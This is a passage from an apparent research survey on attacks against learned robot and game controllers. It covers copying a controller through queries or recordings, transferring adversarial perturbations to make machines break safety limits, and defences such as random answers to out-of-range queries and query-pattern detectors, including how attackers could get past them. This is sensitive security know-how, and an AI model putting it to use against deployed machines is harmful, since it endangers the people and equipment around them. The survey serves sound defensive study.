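Inkawhich and colleagues tested what an eavesdropper can do without access to the environment. The target agents played four Atari games, and the attacker always saw the screen images but did not always see the actions and rewards. The attacker trained whatever model the visible signals allowed, then used it to compute perturbations of the target's input.

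| Signals seen | Model the attacker trains | Effect of its perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| States | Predicts the next screen | Usually the weakest |
| States and rewards | Predicts the future reward from each screen | Generally had to be larger to do the same damage |
| States and actions | Copies the controller | About as strong as those from a model trained in the game itself |

With all three signals, the attacker could also choose when to interfere. It predicted the next screen for every possible action and interfered when the predicted future rewards differed most. This worked much better than interfering at random moments.

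The screen predictor isn't given the controller's actions, but it still learns something about the controller, because the next screen depends on what the controller does. In Breakout, where nothing else moves unpredictably, perturbations made using the predictor were roughly as effective as those made using the copy. In principle, an attacker could also run such a predictor forward to generate more states from the operating distribution, although its errors would build up. Inkawhich and colleagues did not try this.

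The description implies that their attacker observed about 5.3 million steps, assuming each of the 2.5 million training iterations used one batch. Because the attacker watched for so long and the inputs were images with a known range, the experiments don't show how well eavesdropping works on a short recording of unfamiliar sensors.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, used 500 recorded episodes to build a model that predicts an agent's next action, or its next ten, from the current state and a short history of states and actions. To choose the length of the history, they trained versions with different lengths for 1% of the full training time and kept the most accurate. On held-out data, the model predicted the next action correctly 93% of the time in Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart),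 86% in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. For ten actions, the figures were 83%, 82% and 97%.

These error rates estimate the ε in the theorem that Ross and colleagues restate, because they come from states the target visits. But at a 7% error rate, the theorem's limit on the extra cost over 200 steps is 14 times the highest possible cost of the whole run, so it guarantees nothing.

When Zhao and colleagues used the model to perturb the target's input, the attacks weakened as they went on. They hypothesized that the model was inaccurate in states missing from its training data. They did not test this separately, but one would expect it if the perturbations pushed the target away from the recorded states.

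### Running the target in its environment

An attacker with both a simulator and query access can send each simulated state to the target and return the target's action to the simulator. Every query is then a state that the simulated machine visits. A Hopper run takes at most 1,000 queries, so a hundred runs take at most 100,000, the number Stealthy Imitation uses in a single round. The attacker can also use DAgger to correct the surrogate's mistakes.

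*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can run the target in its normal environment but doesn't know its network or training algorithm. The attacker copies the target with generative adversarial imitation learning, the method that inspired the discriminator in Stealthy Imitation. The surrogate acts in the environment and learns to make its states and actions indistinguishable from the target's. This brings its operating distribution closer to the target's, so the attacker doesn't need an explicit estimate of where the target operates.

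The surrogate is trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it copied the target much better when both used the same one. Chen and colleagues therefore identify the target's algorithm first. They trained 50 controllers with each of five algorithms, then trained a classifier on the controllers' action sequences. On Cartpole, the classifier identified the right algorithm for 82% of sequences, compared with 20% for random guessing. The 82% may be somewhat too high, because a random split can put sequences from the same controller into both the training and the test data. On targets trained with different settings, accuracy was between 72% and 80%.

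In 30 repetitions on Cartpole, surrogates trained with the target's algorithm often earned as much reward as the target, while those trained with a different algorithm rarely did. The attacker can measure each surrogate's reward, so it can repeat the process until one matches the target.

Chen and colleagues copied controllers whose owner had trained them to give preset answers to five artificial states, as a watermark to prove ownership. The copies earned the same reward as the targets in the normal environment but did not reproduce the watermark, which lay outside normal operation. Losing the watermark helps a thief, but a copy could also lack the target's emergency behaviour for the same reason.

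A simulator can also produce varied data when the attacker doesn't know what the machine will be doing. *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (Kim, Narendran and colleagues, 2024) studied a drone's state estimator, the program that works out position and velocity from sensor readings. The attacker faces the same problem of coverage with an estimator as with a controller. The team flew a simulated drone on random walks, with each waypoint a fixed distance from the last in a random direction. Twelve of these missions gave 2,275 training samples. The recordings contained 2,020 variables, most of which never changed, and the team kept only those that affected the output.

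The random walks contained no circular flight, yet models trained on them also worked on circular missions. In one test, the attack was detected once the position exceeded about 77 metres, far outside the training data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a drastic change between data collection and deployment limits the method. Random walks also show only where a drone can go, so the attacker would have to run a particular controller to find out where it takes the drone.

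### Listing the controllers that training could have produced

An attacker who knows how the owner trained a controller can narrow down its possible parameters before watching it. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows the network's structure and roughly knows the reward and the dynamics. The attacker can then approximate J(θ), the expected total reward of a controller with parameters θ. If training stopped at a peak of J, the gradient of J is zero there, so the attacker looks for every θ where the gradient is near zero.

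It evaluates its version of J on a grid of parameter values, estimates the slopes by changing one parameter at a time by a small step c, and fits a smooth function to them. For each parameter, the error of the fitted slope is at most

e = cL + 2m/c + ζ + η(L₁ + L₂)

The first term is the error from using a finite step, where L limits how fast the true slope can change. The second comes from the attacker's estimate of J, which is off by at most m at each end of the step. The third, ζ, is the largest misfit at a grid point. The last accounts for error between grid points, where η is the grid spacing and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the fitted and estimated slopes can change.

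A smaller step reduces the first term but increases the second. Their sum is lowest at c = √(2m/L), where it equals 2√(2mL). Knowing J a hundred times more accurately therefore shrinks this part of the error only tenfold.

A solver then lists parameter vectors whose fitted slopes are all within e of zero, each at least b from those already listed, until it finds no more. The target's parameters also meet the slope condition, so at least one listed vector must lie within b of them, or the solver would have found another. If the action changes by at most G per unit of distance between parameter vectors, setting b to ψ/G or less keeps that listed vector's action within ψ of the target's in every state, including states the machine never visits.

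In the second phase, the attacker watches the controller and discards every candidate whose action differs from the observed one by more than ψ. Sajid and colleagues ran this phase 25 times on each of two simple tasks, with 150 observations per run.

| Task | Candidates listed | Candidates within b of the target | Candidates left: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2,047 | 5 | 4.2 (1–13) |
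| Mountain car | 9,136 | 7 | 6.1 (2–23) |

The last two columns are inconsistent. Every candidate within b of the target should stay within ψ of the target's actions and survive, so at least five should remain on the pendulum and seven on the mountain car, but in some runs only one or two did. Sajid and colleagues estimated G from data, and their estimate was probably too low, so the guarantee is less reliable in practice than in the theorem.

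On the mountain car, one run left three candidates. One of these matched the target along the whole observed path but differed from it by more than the tolerance elsewhere. An attacker who only watches can't rule that candidate out, but an attacker who can also send queries could choose a state where the candidates disagree.

The method also assumes that training ended where the gradient is zero, but engineers often stop after a fixed number of steps. The number of parameters is a bigger obstacle. The pendulum's network had 11, but a small Hopper controller with one hidden layer of 64 units has 963, and a grid with just two values for each would have about 10²⁹⁰ points. If a controller is small enough that its candidate parameter settings can be listed, though, the attacker could simulate each remaining candidate and predict its operating distribution, even under conditions that haven't occurred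 yet.

### From behaviour back to the environment

An attacker without a simulator may be able to use the controller's behaviour to help build one. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) try to infer the environment in which a controller was trained. Different environments can lead to the same behaviour, so there is generally no unique answer. They therefore give the attacker the possible states and actions, the reward and the distribution of starting states, along with either rules that the environment must obey or a list of candidate environments.

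The test of the version with rules used 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 cells. The controller received its distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, and the attacker knew, for example, that walls were one cell thick and that all free cells were connected. A genetic algorithm proposed floor plans, trained a controller for each and counted the states in which that controller chose the same action as the target. It then kept and recombined the best plans.

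This recovered 95.8% of the cells, missing about two per plan, when the target revealed the probability of each action. When the target revealed only its chosen action, as in *Stealthy Imitation*, it recovered 89.6%, missing about five per plan. Random search got 69% and 61% right in the two cases, so the gains over it were about 27 and 29 percentage points.

One test of the version with a list of candidates used Hopper, with six possible machines that had a light or heavy torso, slippery or rough joints, or weak or strong motors. Pan and colleagues trained controllers on each machine and recorded the mean and variance of each controller's returns on all six. From these 12 numbers, a classifier correctly identified the machine a new controller was trained on 81.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

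The classifier needed the whole pattern of returns, because the highest return didn't always single out the right machine. In a car-racing simulator, a controller trained on a normal road did equally well on rough and very rough ones. The list of candidates also always included the right machine, and an attacker that doesn't know what kind of machine it faces couldn't write such a list. An attacker that does find the right environment can run the target there and collect states directly, but if it picks a similar one by mistake, the states will be those of a slightly different machine.

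### How the routes compare with queries alone

| Route | What the attacker needs | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | The number of inputs and outputs, and millions of answers | Any state it chooses to send | Which combinations of inputs really occur, and rare groups of states |
| Watching | The states, and the actions to make a copy | The states in the recordings | Rare events, recoveries and later conditions |
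| Running the target | The machine or a good simulator | Normal operation, plus the surrogate's own mistakes if it can ask about them | Behaviour that normal runs never trigger, and errors in the simulator |
| Listing candidates | The network's structure, and roughly the reward and dynamics | All states, in theory | Networks with more than a few parameters |
| Inferring the environment | The reward, the possible states and actions, and rules or candidates | Whatever the inferred environment produces | Features that don't affect the target's behaviour |

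Watching and querying make up for each other's weaknesses. In simulation, Kim and colleagues combined them by adding random noise to the 2,275 recorded samples and querying the estimator with the results, which gave 79,625 training examples. Starting from recordings kept the queries in the right region, while adding noise extended them to nearby inputs that the recordings alone would miss. On a physical drone, they made no such queries and collected 94,543 examples from 155 flights.

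Zhuang and colleagues did not test a search that starts from a short recording. On Hopper, the means and spreads from a few eight-second runs would probably estimate the distribution better than their search did after 10 million queries.

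## Does a better estimate make adversarial perturbations work better?

A copied controller that runs the machine by itself needs to choose good actions in every state it reaches. A surrogate used to mislead the target doesn't, because the target keeps running the machine. The attacker uses the surrogate only to find a small change to the target's readings that would make the target act badly. This can work if the surrogate responds to changes in the readings roughly as the target does, near the states the target visits.

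Compounding errors can ruin a copy of the target, but they help the attacker when a perturbation works, because the target is then the one making them. A failed perturbation sets the attacker back little, because the attacker can try another at the next step.

An attacker who can alter a controller's readings can often see them first, as in most of the attacks below, and could record them instead of estimating where the controller operates. An estimate made from queries alone would therefore mainly help an attacker who prepares the surrogate before getting access to the readings, or who can shift the readings without seeing them.

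### What the surrogate has to get right

Near a given state, the target's output is approximately linear. If each input i shifts by δᵢ, the output changes by about Σ wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the output's slope with respect to that input. If no input may shift by more than ε, the largest change is about ε Σ|wᵢ|, which the fast gradient method achieves by shifting each input by ε, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.

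The attacker doesn't know the target's slopes, wᵢ, so it uses the signs of the surrogate's slopes instead. If those signs are right for inputs that make up a share p of Σ|wᵢ|, the perturbation achieves 2p − 1 of the largest possible change. Suppose the target's slopes are 3, −1 and 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The best perturbation changes the output by 0.45. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for only the smallest slope, the change is still 0.35. If it has the wrong sign for only the largest, the change is −0.15, which moves the output in the wrong direction.

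A surrogate can copy the target's actions closely and still have the wrong slopes. Suppose its action differs from the target's by 0.01 × sin(100s), where s is one of the inputs. Its action is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope is off by up to 1. If the target's slope is 0.5, the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign in a third of states. Conversely, a surrogate whose action is always 0.5 too high would copy the actions poorly but have exactly the right slopes.

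Coverage matters because training does not constrain the surrogate's slopes in regions where it has no data. If the target is smooth, its slopes may be similar in neighbouring regions, so a somewhat inaccurate estimate may be good enough. If the estimate is far off, the signs could be little better than random, and random signs achieve nothing on average.

*Gradient alignment* measures how closely the surrogate's slopes match the target's in direction. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that for handwritten-digit classifiers, perturbations computed on the surrogate and on the target were more alike when this alignment was higher. As the formula shows, the damage also depends on the size of the target's slopes, which a better estimate can't increase.

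### Surrogates that never learned from the target

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to use adversarial perturbations against trained controllers. They trained controllers for four Atari games with three algorithms, then computed perturbations on one controller (the surrogate) and applied them to another (the target). They trained each surrogate on the same game as its target, but without querying the target.

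The perturbations did the most damage when the attacker used the target's own network, less when it used another controller trained by the same algorithm, and least when the algorithm differed. Even with a different algorithm, they significantly reduced the target's score in most games. So a surrogate that learned from another controller's states can be good enough for an attack, at least when the inputs are images from a game the attacker can play.

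Switching algorithms made little difference in most cases when the attacker made large changes to a few influential pixels instead of small changes to every pixel. This fits the formula if the same pixels tend to have the most influence on different controllers.

On Pong, Chen and colleagues also found that perturbations succeeded more often when the surrogate and the target used algorithms from the same family, which they attribute to more similar gradients. But their surrogate was a copy of the target, while the comparison models were trained independently, so copying may explain part of the improvement.

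A wider mixture of states doesn't necessarily help either. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* trained its attack on 40,000 trajectories from one substitute controller, and then on the same number from controllers trained with two or three different algorithms. On Pong and Qbert, the attacks were similarly effective, but those trained on mixtures took longer to give stable results.

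### Good coverage does not guarantee transfer

Kalra and colleagues kept coverage nearly constant in their experiments. For each attack, they computed one fixed pattern and added it to every camera image the target received. They computed all the patterns from human demonstrations of the task, so every attacker worked with realistic states. The robot had to lift a cube (Lift), move a can into a bin (Can) or fit a square nut onto a rod (Square).

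The table shows how often three of the five targets still succeeded. The ranges cover patterns computed on the other four algorithms. The noise had the same maximum size as those patterns.

| Target | Lift: noise, % | Lift: transferred, % | Can: noise, % | Can: transferred, % | Square: noise, % | Square: transferred, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavioural cloning | 100 | 93–100 | 72 | 1–47 | 64 | 4–63 |
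| Cloning with a memory of past images | 41 | 11–34 | 83 | 11–57 | 41 | 0–4 |
| Diffusion Policy, which refines random actions in steps | 100 | 99–100 | 99 | 31–88 | 96 | 87–93 |

The largest reduction on Lift, 88%, was for the controller with a memory. Random noise alone cut that controller's success rate from 95% to 41%, so a large part of the reduction isn't evidence of transfer. On Can and Square, many patterns reduced success rates far more than noise did.

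Transfer ranged from almost none to nearly complete, although every attacker had realistic states and all the algorithms used the same type of image-processing network. On Square, a pattern computed on Diffusion Policy reduced plain cloning to 4%, while one computed on a third algorithm, implicit behavioural cloning, left it at 63%, about the same as with noise. An attacker with a perfect estimate of the operating distribution could therefore still choose a surrogate whose perturbations don't work.

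### More observations of the target

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* gives the clearest evidence that more data from the target improves transfer. Behzadan and Hsu imitated controllers that balance a pole on a cart, using 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 recorded steps. They counted how often a perturbation computed on the surrogate changed the target's action in a 500-step run.

| Algorithm that trained the target | 1,000 steps observed | 2,500 steps | 5,000 steps |
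|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO2 | 75 | 113 | 174 |

The paper's explanation is that more observations bring the surrogate's training distribution closer to the target's. That is plausible, but more observations also give the surrogate more examples in regions it already covers. The count includes only states where the attacker first found a perturbation that fooled the surrogate, so a low count could mean that few perturbations transferred or that the attacker found few to try.

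In another experiment, the number of observations hardly mattered. The attacker used its imitation of the controller to judge which action would be worst for the target, and learned when to force that action. With only 6 to 11 interventions per run, the targets lost between 478 and 491 points on average, even when the attacker had observed only 1,000 steps. But Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every intervention would produce the intended action. Their results suggest that an attacker needs few observations to learn which actions do harm, but more to find the perturbations that cause those actions.

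### Twenty recordings and a matching environment

Fan and colleagues studied controllers trained to respect a safety limit, such as a maximum speed or a boundary. Their attacker uses its 20 recorded runs to fit a model that predicts the next state. It also trains a surrogate controller in a matching environment and learns a score that separates the recorded states from those the surrogate reached while learning. The attack looks for the perturbation that would lead the surrogate to the next state least like the recordings. The attacker therefore chooses perturbations using its knowledge of the operating distribution.

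The tests of the attack covered four tasks with simulated cars and drones and one simulated road, each with three limits on the size of the perturbation. The main measure of damage was the number of steps in which the machine broke its safety limit. At the largest perturbations, that number rose from about one or fewer to between 55 and 257 of 300 steps on the car and drone tasks, and to 12 of up to 1,001 steps on the road. The controller's reward on the road hardly changed, so an owner who monitored only the reward would probably miss the attack.

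The attack did more damage than every baseline with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions, but those baselines were all random noise. On one drone task, noise did about twice as much damage as the attack at the middle limit. In a larger comparison with independently trained targets, the attack beat random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions when it used the target's own recordings.

Recordings of a different controller doing the same task worked about as well as the target's own. Over 11 pairs of controllers, the median ratio of damage from attacks using the other controller's recordings to damage from attacks using the target's own was 1.03. Attacks using the other controller's recordings beat random noise in 25 of the 33 conditions. On one car task, the attack failed with the target's own recordings but worked with the other controller's, raising the number of unsafe steps from 5 to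 102 in one direction and from 0 to 130 in the other.

This suggests that knowing how a competent controller behaves on the task matters more to an attacker than knowing where the target operates. But the controllers in each pair shared an environment and a task, so their operating distributions were probably similar. Fan and colleagues did not test recordings from another task or from a machine that moves differently.

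They also replaced the learned score with three simpler measures of how unusual a state is, fitted to the recordings alone. One was an independent Gaussian for each input, the same kind of estimate that the query-only attack produces. The others were a Gaussian with correlations and a measure of the distance to the nearest recorded states. Attacks using the learned score did more damage than those using the best of the three in 9 of 12 conditions. At the middle limit, for example, they caused 97 unsafe steps on one car task, compared with 63 with the best simple measure.

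A state can be unusual without being unsafe, so a better density estimate alone might not close this gap. The results give only the best of the three measures in each condition, so they don't show whether the Gaussian with correlations beat the independent ones.

The attack also worked on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with 10 of 25 when the attacker used the same surrogate but aimed only to change the robot's actions as much as possible. It never left the track under random noise. The choice of goal therefore made a large difference.

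### Controllers hardened against perturbations

Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on six controllers that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations. Three were trained on perturbed or noisy states. The other three were penalized during training for changing their actions much when the state changed slightly. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps in runs of up to 300 steps, at the middle limit.

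| Training of the target | Car, circular course | Drone, circular course | Drone, straight course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 43 | 66 |
| Practice with perturbed or noisy states | 65–72 | 29–47 | 108–259 |
| Penalty for sensitivity | 1–56 | 10–15 | 0–29 |

The last entry covers two versions because the third could barely do the task. Training with perturbations helped against random noise but gave little consistent protection against the attack. The increase on the straight drone course is partly due to a low baseline, since the attack was unusually weak against the ordinary controller there.

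The penalty helped protect the target on every task. It reduces the target's slopes, so even a perturbation with the right signs has less effect. The attacker's models fitted the hardened controllers about as well as the ordinary ones, so the protection didn't come from making the target harder to model. On the straight drone course, however, the penalty also reduced the reward without an attack from 1,137 to 553.

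Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, applied the penalty most strongly early in a run. Compared with a uniform penalty, this improved performance on the original task by 28% and gave similar protection against the attacks they studied.

Leaving a safety margin also helped. Some car controllers drove more slowly than the ordinary one and had no unsafe steps at the two smaller limits. At the largest limit, they had 29 to 68 unsafe steps, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller.

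### When the attacker already knows the direction

An accurate surrogate adds little if the attacker can only change the readings in one direction. At the simulated junction that Saleh and colleagues studied, the attacker can only exaggerate its own queue, so it knows to use a positive perturbation without learning anything about the controller.

Without an attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average. With up to ten false vehicles in each of the attacker's two lanes, the average wait rose to 15.4 seconds using the 79% accurate surrogate, which had data from only the attacker's own road, and to 16.7 seconds using the 99% accurate one, which had data from the whole junction. With up to 20 false vehicles per lane, the less accurate surrogate caused a slightly longer wait, 27.2 seconds compared with 26.7.

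Always reporting the maximum, without any surrogate, gave waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds. The success of the 79% surrogate is therefore weak evidence that rough copies are good enough in general. Adding a random number of false vehicles did less damage, with waits of 9.8 and 16.2 seconds. With the surrogate, however, the attacker could leave about a quarter of the reports unchanged and choose between causing general delay and getting more green time for itself.

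Even the controller's own gradients hardly helped an attacker with the same restrictions. When Saleh and colleagues removed the restrictions and let the attacker change every input up or down, the wait rose to 56 seconds. A good surrogate might matter much more in that case, because the attacker has to choose among many directions, but Saleh and colleagues ran this test only with the controller's own gradients.

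### No study varies the estimate alone

No published study appears to change only the attacker's estimate of the operating distribution and measure how well perturbations transfer. Zhuang and colleagues distorted their estimates while keeping the number of queries fixed, but they measured how well the surrogates performed as controllers. For the cart and pole, varying the number of observations changed both the amount of data and its coverage.

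Fan and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added noise to the recordings or replaced up to half of them with runs of a random controller. This increased the errors of the attacker's surrogate and its model of the machine by up to a hundredfold. On the circular drone course, the attack did less damage than with clean recordings in 14 of 15 conditions. The damage was 0.71 to 1.25 times the clean-recording level on the circular car course, and 0.16 to 25 times that level on the straight drone course.

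Worse data therefore didn't reliably weaken the attack. But spoiling the recordings changed the surrogate, the model of the machine and the attack's goal together, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the estimate. A better estimate probably helps when the surrogate would otherwise have little data near the target's states, and helps much less once the surrogate has enough data there.

### Keeping false states plausible

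An attacker can also use the estimate to avoid sending states that look impossible. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, did this for classifiers. Their attacker changes a malicious file so that a detector accepts it, by minimising

ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

while keeping x within a set distance of the original file. Here ĝ is the surrogate's score, which is high for malicious files. The sum is a kernel density estimate: it places a bump k of width h on each of n known legitimate files xᵢ. The weight λ determines how strongly the search prefers files that resemble them.

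This term makes the file look normal and also keeps the search where the surrogate is reliable. Without it, the search may end in a region with almost no data, where the surrogate predicts success but the real detector may still flag the file.

In tests on malicious PDF files, the density term's effect depended on the detector. Attacks on linear detectors already worked after 5 to 10 additions to the file, and the density term made them less successful because it made the search less direct. A neural network's output was often flat far from its decision boundary, so a search that followed only the gradient got stuck. The density term was critical in those cases because it gave the search a direction.

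For a controller, the estimate shows how far each reading can move without becoming unusual. For the fully trained Hopper controller, moving the torso angle by 0.1 radians from its mean makes the reading about 12 times less probable, while moving the foot's angular velocity by 0.1 radians per second barely changes the probability. Fan and colleagues used a single limit for all inputs in their raw units, which doesn't account for this difference.

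Independent Gaussians worked best for copying the controller, but they are a poor test of whether a state is plausible. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Independent Gaussians give the same probability to a state where both are one standard deviation above their means and to a state where one is above and the other below. If the inputs are jointly Gaussian, the second state is about 13,000 times less probable. An attacker who wants to copy the controller wastes only some queries on such states, but one who wants to go unnoticed could be detected from a single reading.

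Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, define plausibility without a density. They call a state *natural* if it is a small change from one the machine can reach, and look for such states close to simulated safe runs. They change the machine's actual state rather than its readings, as a bump in the ground might, and then let the controller continue. For all 20 controllers tested, a guided search found more states that led to a safety failure than random changes did. On Hopper, for example, 2.0–5.3% of guided attempts led to failure, compared with 0.4–1.7% of random ones.

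For the simulated robots, Xiong and colleagues chose the size of the change by increasing it until random changes caused at least one failure in every controller. This makes it possible to compare the searches, but it doesn't show that the changes would occur in practice. For the aircraft and several other systems, they used the benchmarks' own ranges.

### Attacks that run the target during training

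An attacker who can run the target while training the attack needs neither an estimate nor a copy. Yamabe and colleagues train a second controller whose action is the false state that the target will see. For this second controller, the target is simply part of the environment. If the true state is s and the false state is ŝ, the probability that the next state is s′ is

Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · p(s′|s, a)

where π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the target chooses action a, and p describes how the machine responds. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train the attacking controller by trial and error, without gradients from the target. Their attacker provides demonstrations of the behaviour it wants, and learns to make the target imitate them. Even when it couldn't see the target's actions, it performed competitively with attacks that had full access to the target's network.

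*SEBA* (2025) takes a similar approach to controllers that use images. It trains a *shadow critic*, a model that predicts the reward the target will earn when its images are perturbed, and uses its predictions to improve the perturbations. It also learns a simulation of the environment so it can run the real one less often.

These attacks learn from the states the target reaches under attack. Recordings of normal operation may not include those states, because a successful perturbation pushes the machine away from its usual behaviour. An attacker who can only query the target can't train this way, because they see the target's action but not the state that follows.

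## How can an owner hide the operating distribution?

The query-only attack depends on the controller giving a genuine answer to every state, however unrealistic. Zhuang and colleagues propose a defence based on the valid input range, which the owner knows and the attacker doesn't. The controller answers normally if every input lies within the range seen in training, and otherwise returns an action chosen uniformly at random from all the allowed actions.

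An owner could simply refuse to answer queries outside the operating range, but the refusals would reveal that range. Starting from one accepted state, an attacker could vary a single input and halve the interval containing its limit with each query. Twenty queries would locate a limit to within a millionth of the starting interval, so 440 would locate all 22 of Hopper's limits.

For an attacker, knowing the limits is almost as good as knowing the distribution. The smallest and largest of a million draws from a bell curve lie about 4.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the midpoint between the limits estimates the mean, and a tenth of the distance between them estimates the standard deviation. Extreme states from early training would make the estimated distribution too wide, but it would still give the attacker a good start.

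Random answers also mislead the attack's search for states that are hard to imitate, because a surrogate can't learn to predict noise.

### Results at 50 million queries

Zhuang and colleagues tested the defence on the three MuJoCo controllers. The table shows how much the divergence changed from the start to the end of the attack.

| Target | Change in divergence: undefended | Change in divergence: defended | Return ratio: undefended | Return ratio: defended |
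|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −83% | +6% | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D | −83% | +7% | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | −75% | +9% | 47% | 4% |

The defence clearly worked, and its effect on HalfCheetah looks even larger when compared with the undefended copy's five-seed average of 64%. With the defence, the return ratios are about as low as those reported for a budget of zero queries.

The divergence hardly changed under the defence, which suggests that the attack never improved on its starting guess. On Hopper, a run continues only while the torso is above 0.7 metres and the tilt is within 0.2 radians, and only about 4% of the states in the standard starting guess meet both limits. If the training range was close to those limits, at least 96% of the first queries got random answers. Nearly all states would then have looked equally hard to imitate, so the attack would have had no information for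 improving the guess.

The defence might be much less effective against an attacker who starts inside the range. The standard starting guess was already very good for the simulated robot arms, so most queries from it would probably have received true answers. Zhuang and colleagues did not test the defence on the arms.

### The cost to safe operation

Zhuang and colleagues write that the defence does not make the controller less useful, because valid queries still get correct answers. Zhuang repeats this in the dissertation. The claim holds only if the machine never leaves the range covered in training.

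Even a machine that behaves exactly as it did in training will sometimes leave that range. If the range comes from a million independent states, about two in a million later states will fall outside it on any one input, or up to 22 in a million across 11 inputs. Hopper takes 125 readings per second, or 10.8 million a day, so it could receive up to about 240 random actions a day. The true number may be much lower, because early in training controllers visit many extreme states that they later avoid.

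Real machines also change and meet new conditions. The 2026 thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* argues that deployed robots will inevitably encounter situations unlike their training. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. This guidance lists process models that drift over time among the risks of using AI in industrial plants. As a plant drifts, more of its normal readings could fall outside the original range.

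A machine is most likely to leave its operating range after an unusual disturbance, such as a hard push, when it most needs a sensible action. One random torque lasting 0.008 seconds may do no harm, but if it pushes the machine further outside that range, the next action will be random too.

Even a planned response can be dangerous at such a moment. An emergency stop may not be safe in every state of a humanoid's normal operation, and *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies which states allow one. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), Feng, Singh and colleagues developed a monitor that triggers a fallback controller before a fall becomes unavoidable. The monitor treats a state as unrecoverable if its estimate for that state is too uncertain. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and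 Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which a learned controller hands over to a safety controller when a short forecast shows danger.

An owner could use a fallback controller outside the range instead of random actions. This would be safer for the machine but might hide less, because a simple fallback is easy to imitate, so the attack's signal would work again.

The random-answer defence also creates a new weakness. An attacker who can alter sensor readings can push one reading out of range and make all of the controller's actions random, without needing a surrogate.

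The owner can avoid these drawbacks by giving random answers only to outside queries, not to the machine's own sensors. But an owner who can reliably tell outside queries from sensor readings could usually block the outside queries altogether. The defence is therefore most relevant to a controller that runs on a server and receives readings from customers' machines over the same connection an attacker would use.

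### Untrained states inside the range

The controller still returns its true output for every input inside the box defined by the input ranges, and training may not have covered most of that box. If the states seen in training filled an 11-dimensional ball that just touched every side of the box, they would take up less than 0.1% of its volume. The strong correlations among Hopper's inputs would reduce that share further.

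An attacker whose guess lies mostly within the allowed input ranges can still use the difference between familiar and unfamiliar states. The owner could reject unlikely combinations of inputs as well as extreme values, but this stricter test would also reject more of the machine's genuine states.

### Can the attacker spot the false answers?

Zhuang and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about the defence could detect it from the variance of the answers. The simplest check is to send the same state twice. The undefended targets always return the same action for the same state, so two different answers mean the state is out of range. The attacker can then locate the limits of the range as if the controller had rejected the query, but needs twice as many queries.

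In reply, Zhuang and colleagues suggest mapping each out-of-range query to a random or fixed state inside the range and returning the action for that state. The answers would then vary about as much outside the range as inside it. They proposed this improvement but reported no test of it, and every version seems to have a weakness:

- If all out-of-range queries map to one fixed state, they all get the same action. This is trivial to imitate, so the attack's signal would again favour guesses inside the range.
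- If the owner draws a new random state for every query, sending the same query twice still exposes the defence.
- If each query always maps to the same random state, repeated queries get the same answer, but two almost identical queries can get completely different ones. A smooth controller rarely behaves like that.

A better decoy would be smooth but hard to imitate, such as a second neural network trained on a complicated made-up task. However, if a genuine state triggered the decoy, its actions would be no safer than random ones.

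The owner could also have genuine clients add a secret constant to each input before sending a state, and have the controller subtract it. The machine would behave as before, but the operating distribution could lie hundreds of units from the attacker's starting guess. An attacker who compensated by starting with a standard deviation of 1,000 would need 100 million queries in the first round of *Stealthy Imitation*. This idea is also untested, and it fails once an attacker sees a single genuine message.

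### Detecting unusual queries

An owner can also look for clients whose queries follow a suspicious pattern. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early detector of this kind for image classifiers. For each client, the detector measures the distance from a new query to the nearest of a stored set of earlier queries with the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards outliers and tests whether the rest follow a bell curve. Distances from ordinary queries roughly do, but many attacks create new queries by moving old ones a fixed distance, which produces spikes in the distribution of distances.

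On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. The third attack began with about 5,000 random queries, and PRADA detected it only after it changed strategy. *Stealthy Imitation* draws its states independently from a Gaussian, so PRADA might not detect its queries either. In *ES Attack* (2020), PRADA flagged none of 300,000 images that the attack had generated from Gaussian noise.

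But genuine controller data could easily trigger PRADA. Juuti and colleagues found that photographs of a road sign taken from an approaching car caused many false alarms at a strict threshold, because successive pictures were so similar. Hopper's successive readings are also very similar, so the detector might flag a real machine and accept an attacker who sends random states.

An attacker can also evade PRADA by adding dummy queries that restore the bell curve. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, this took 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one.

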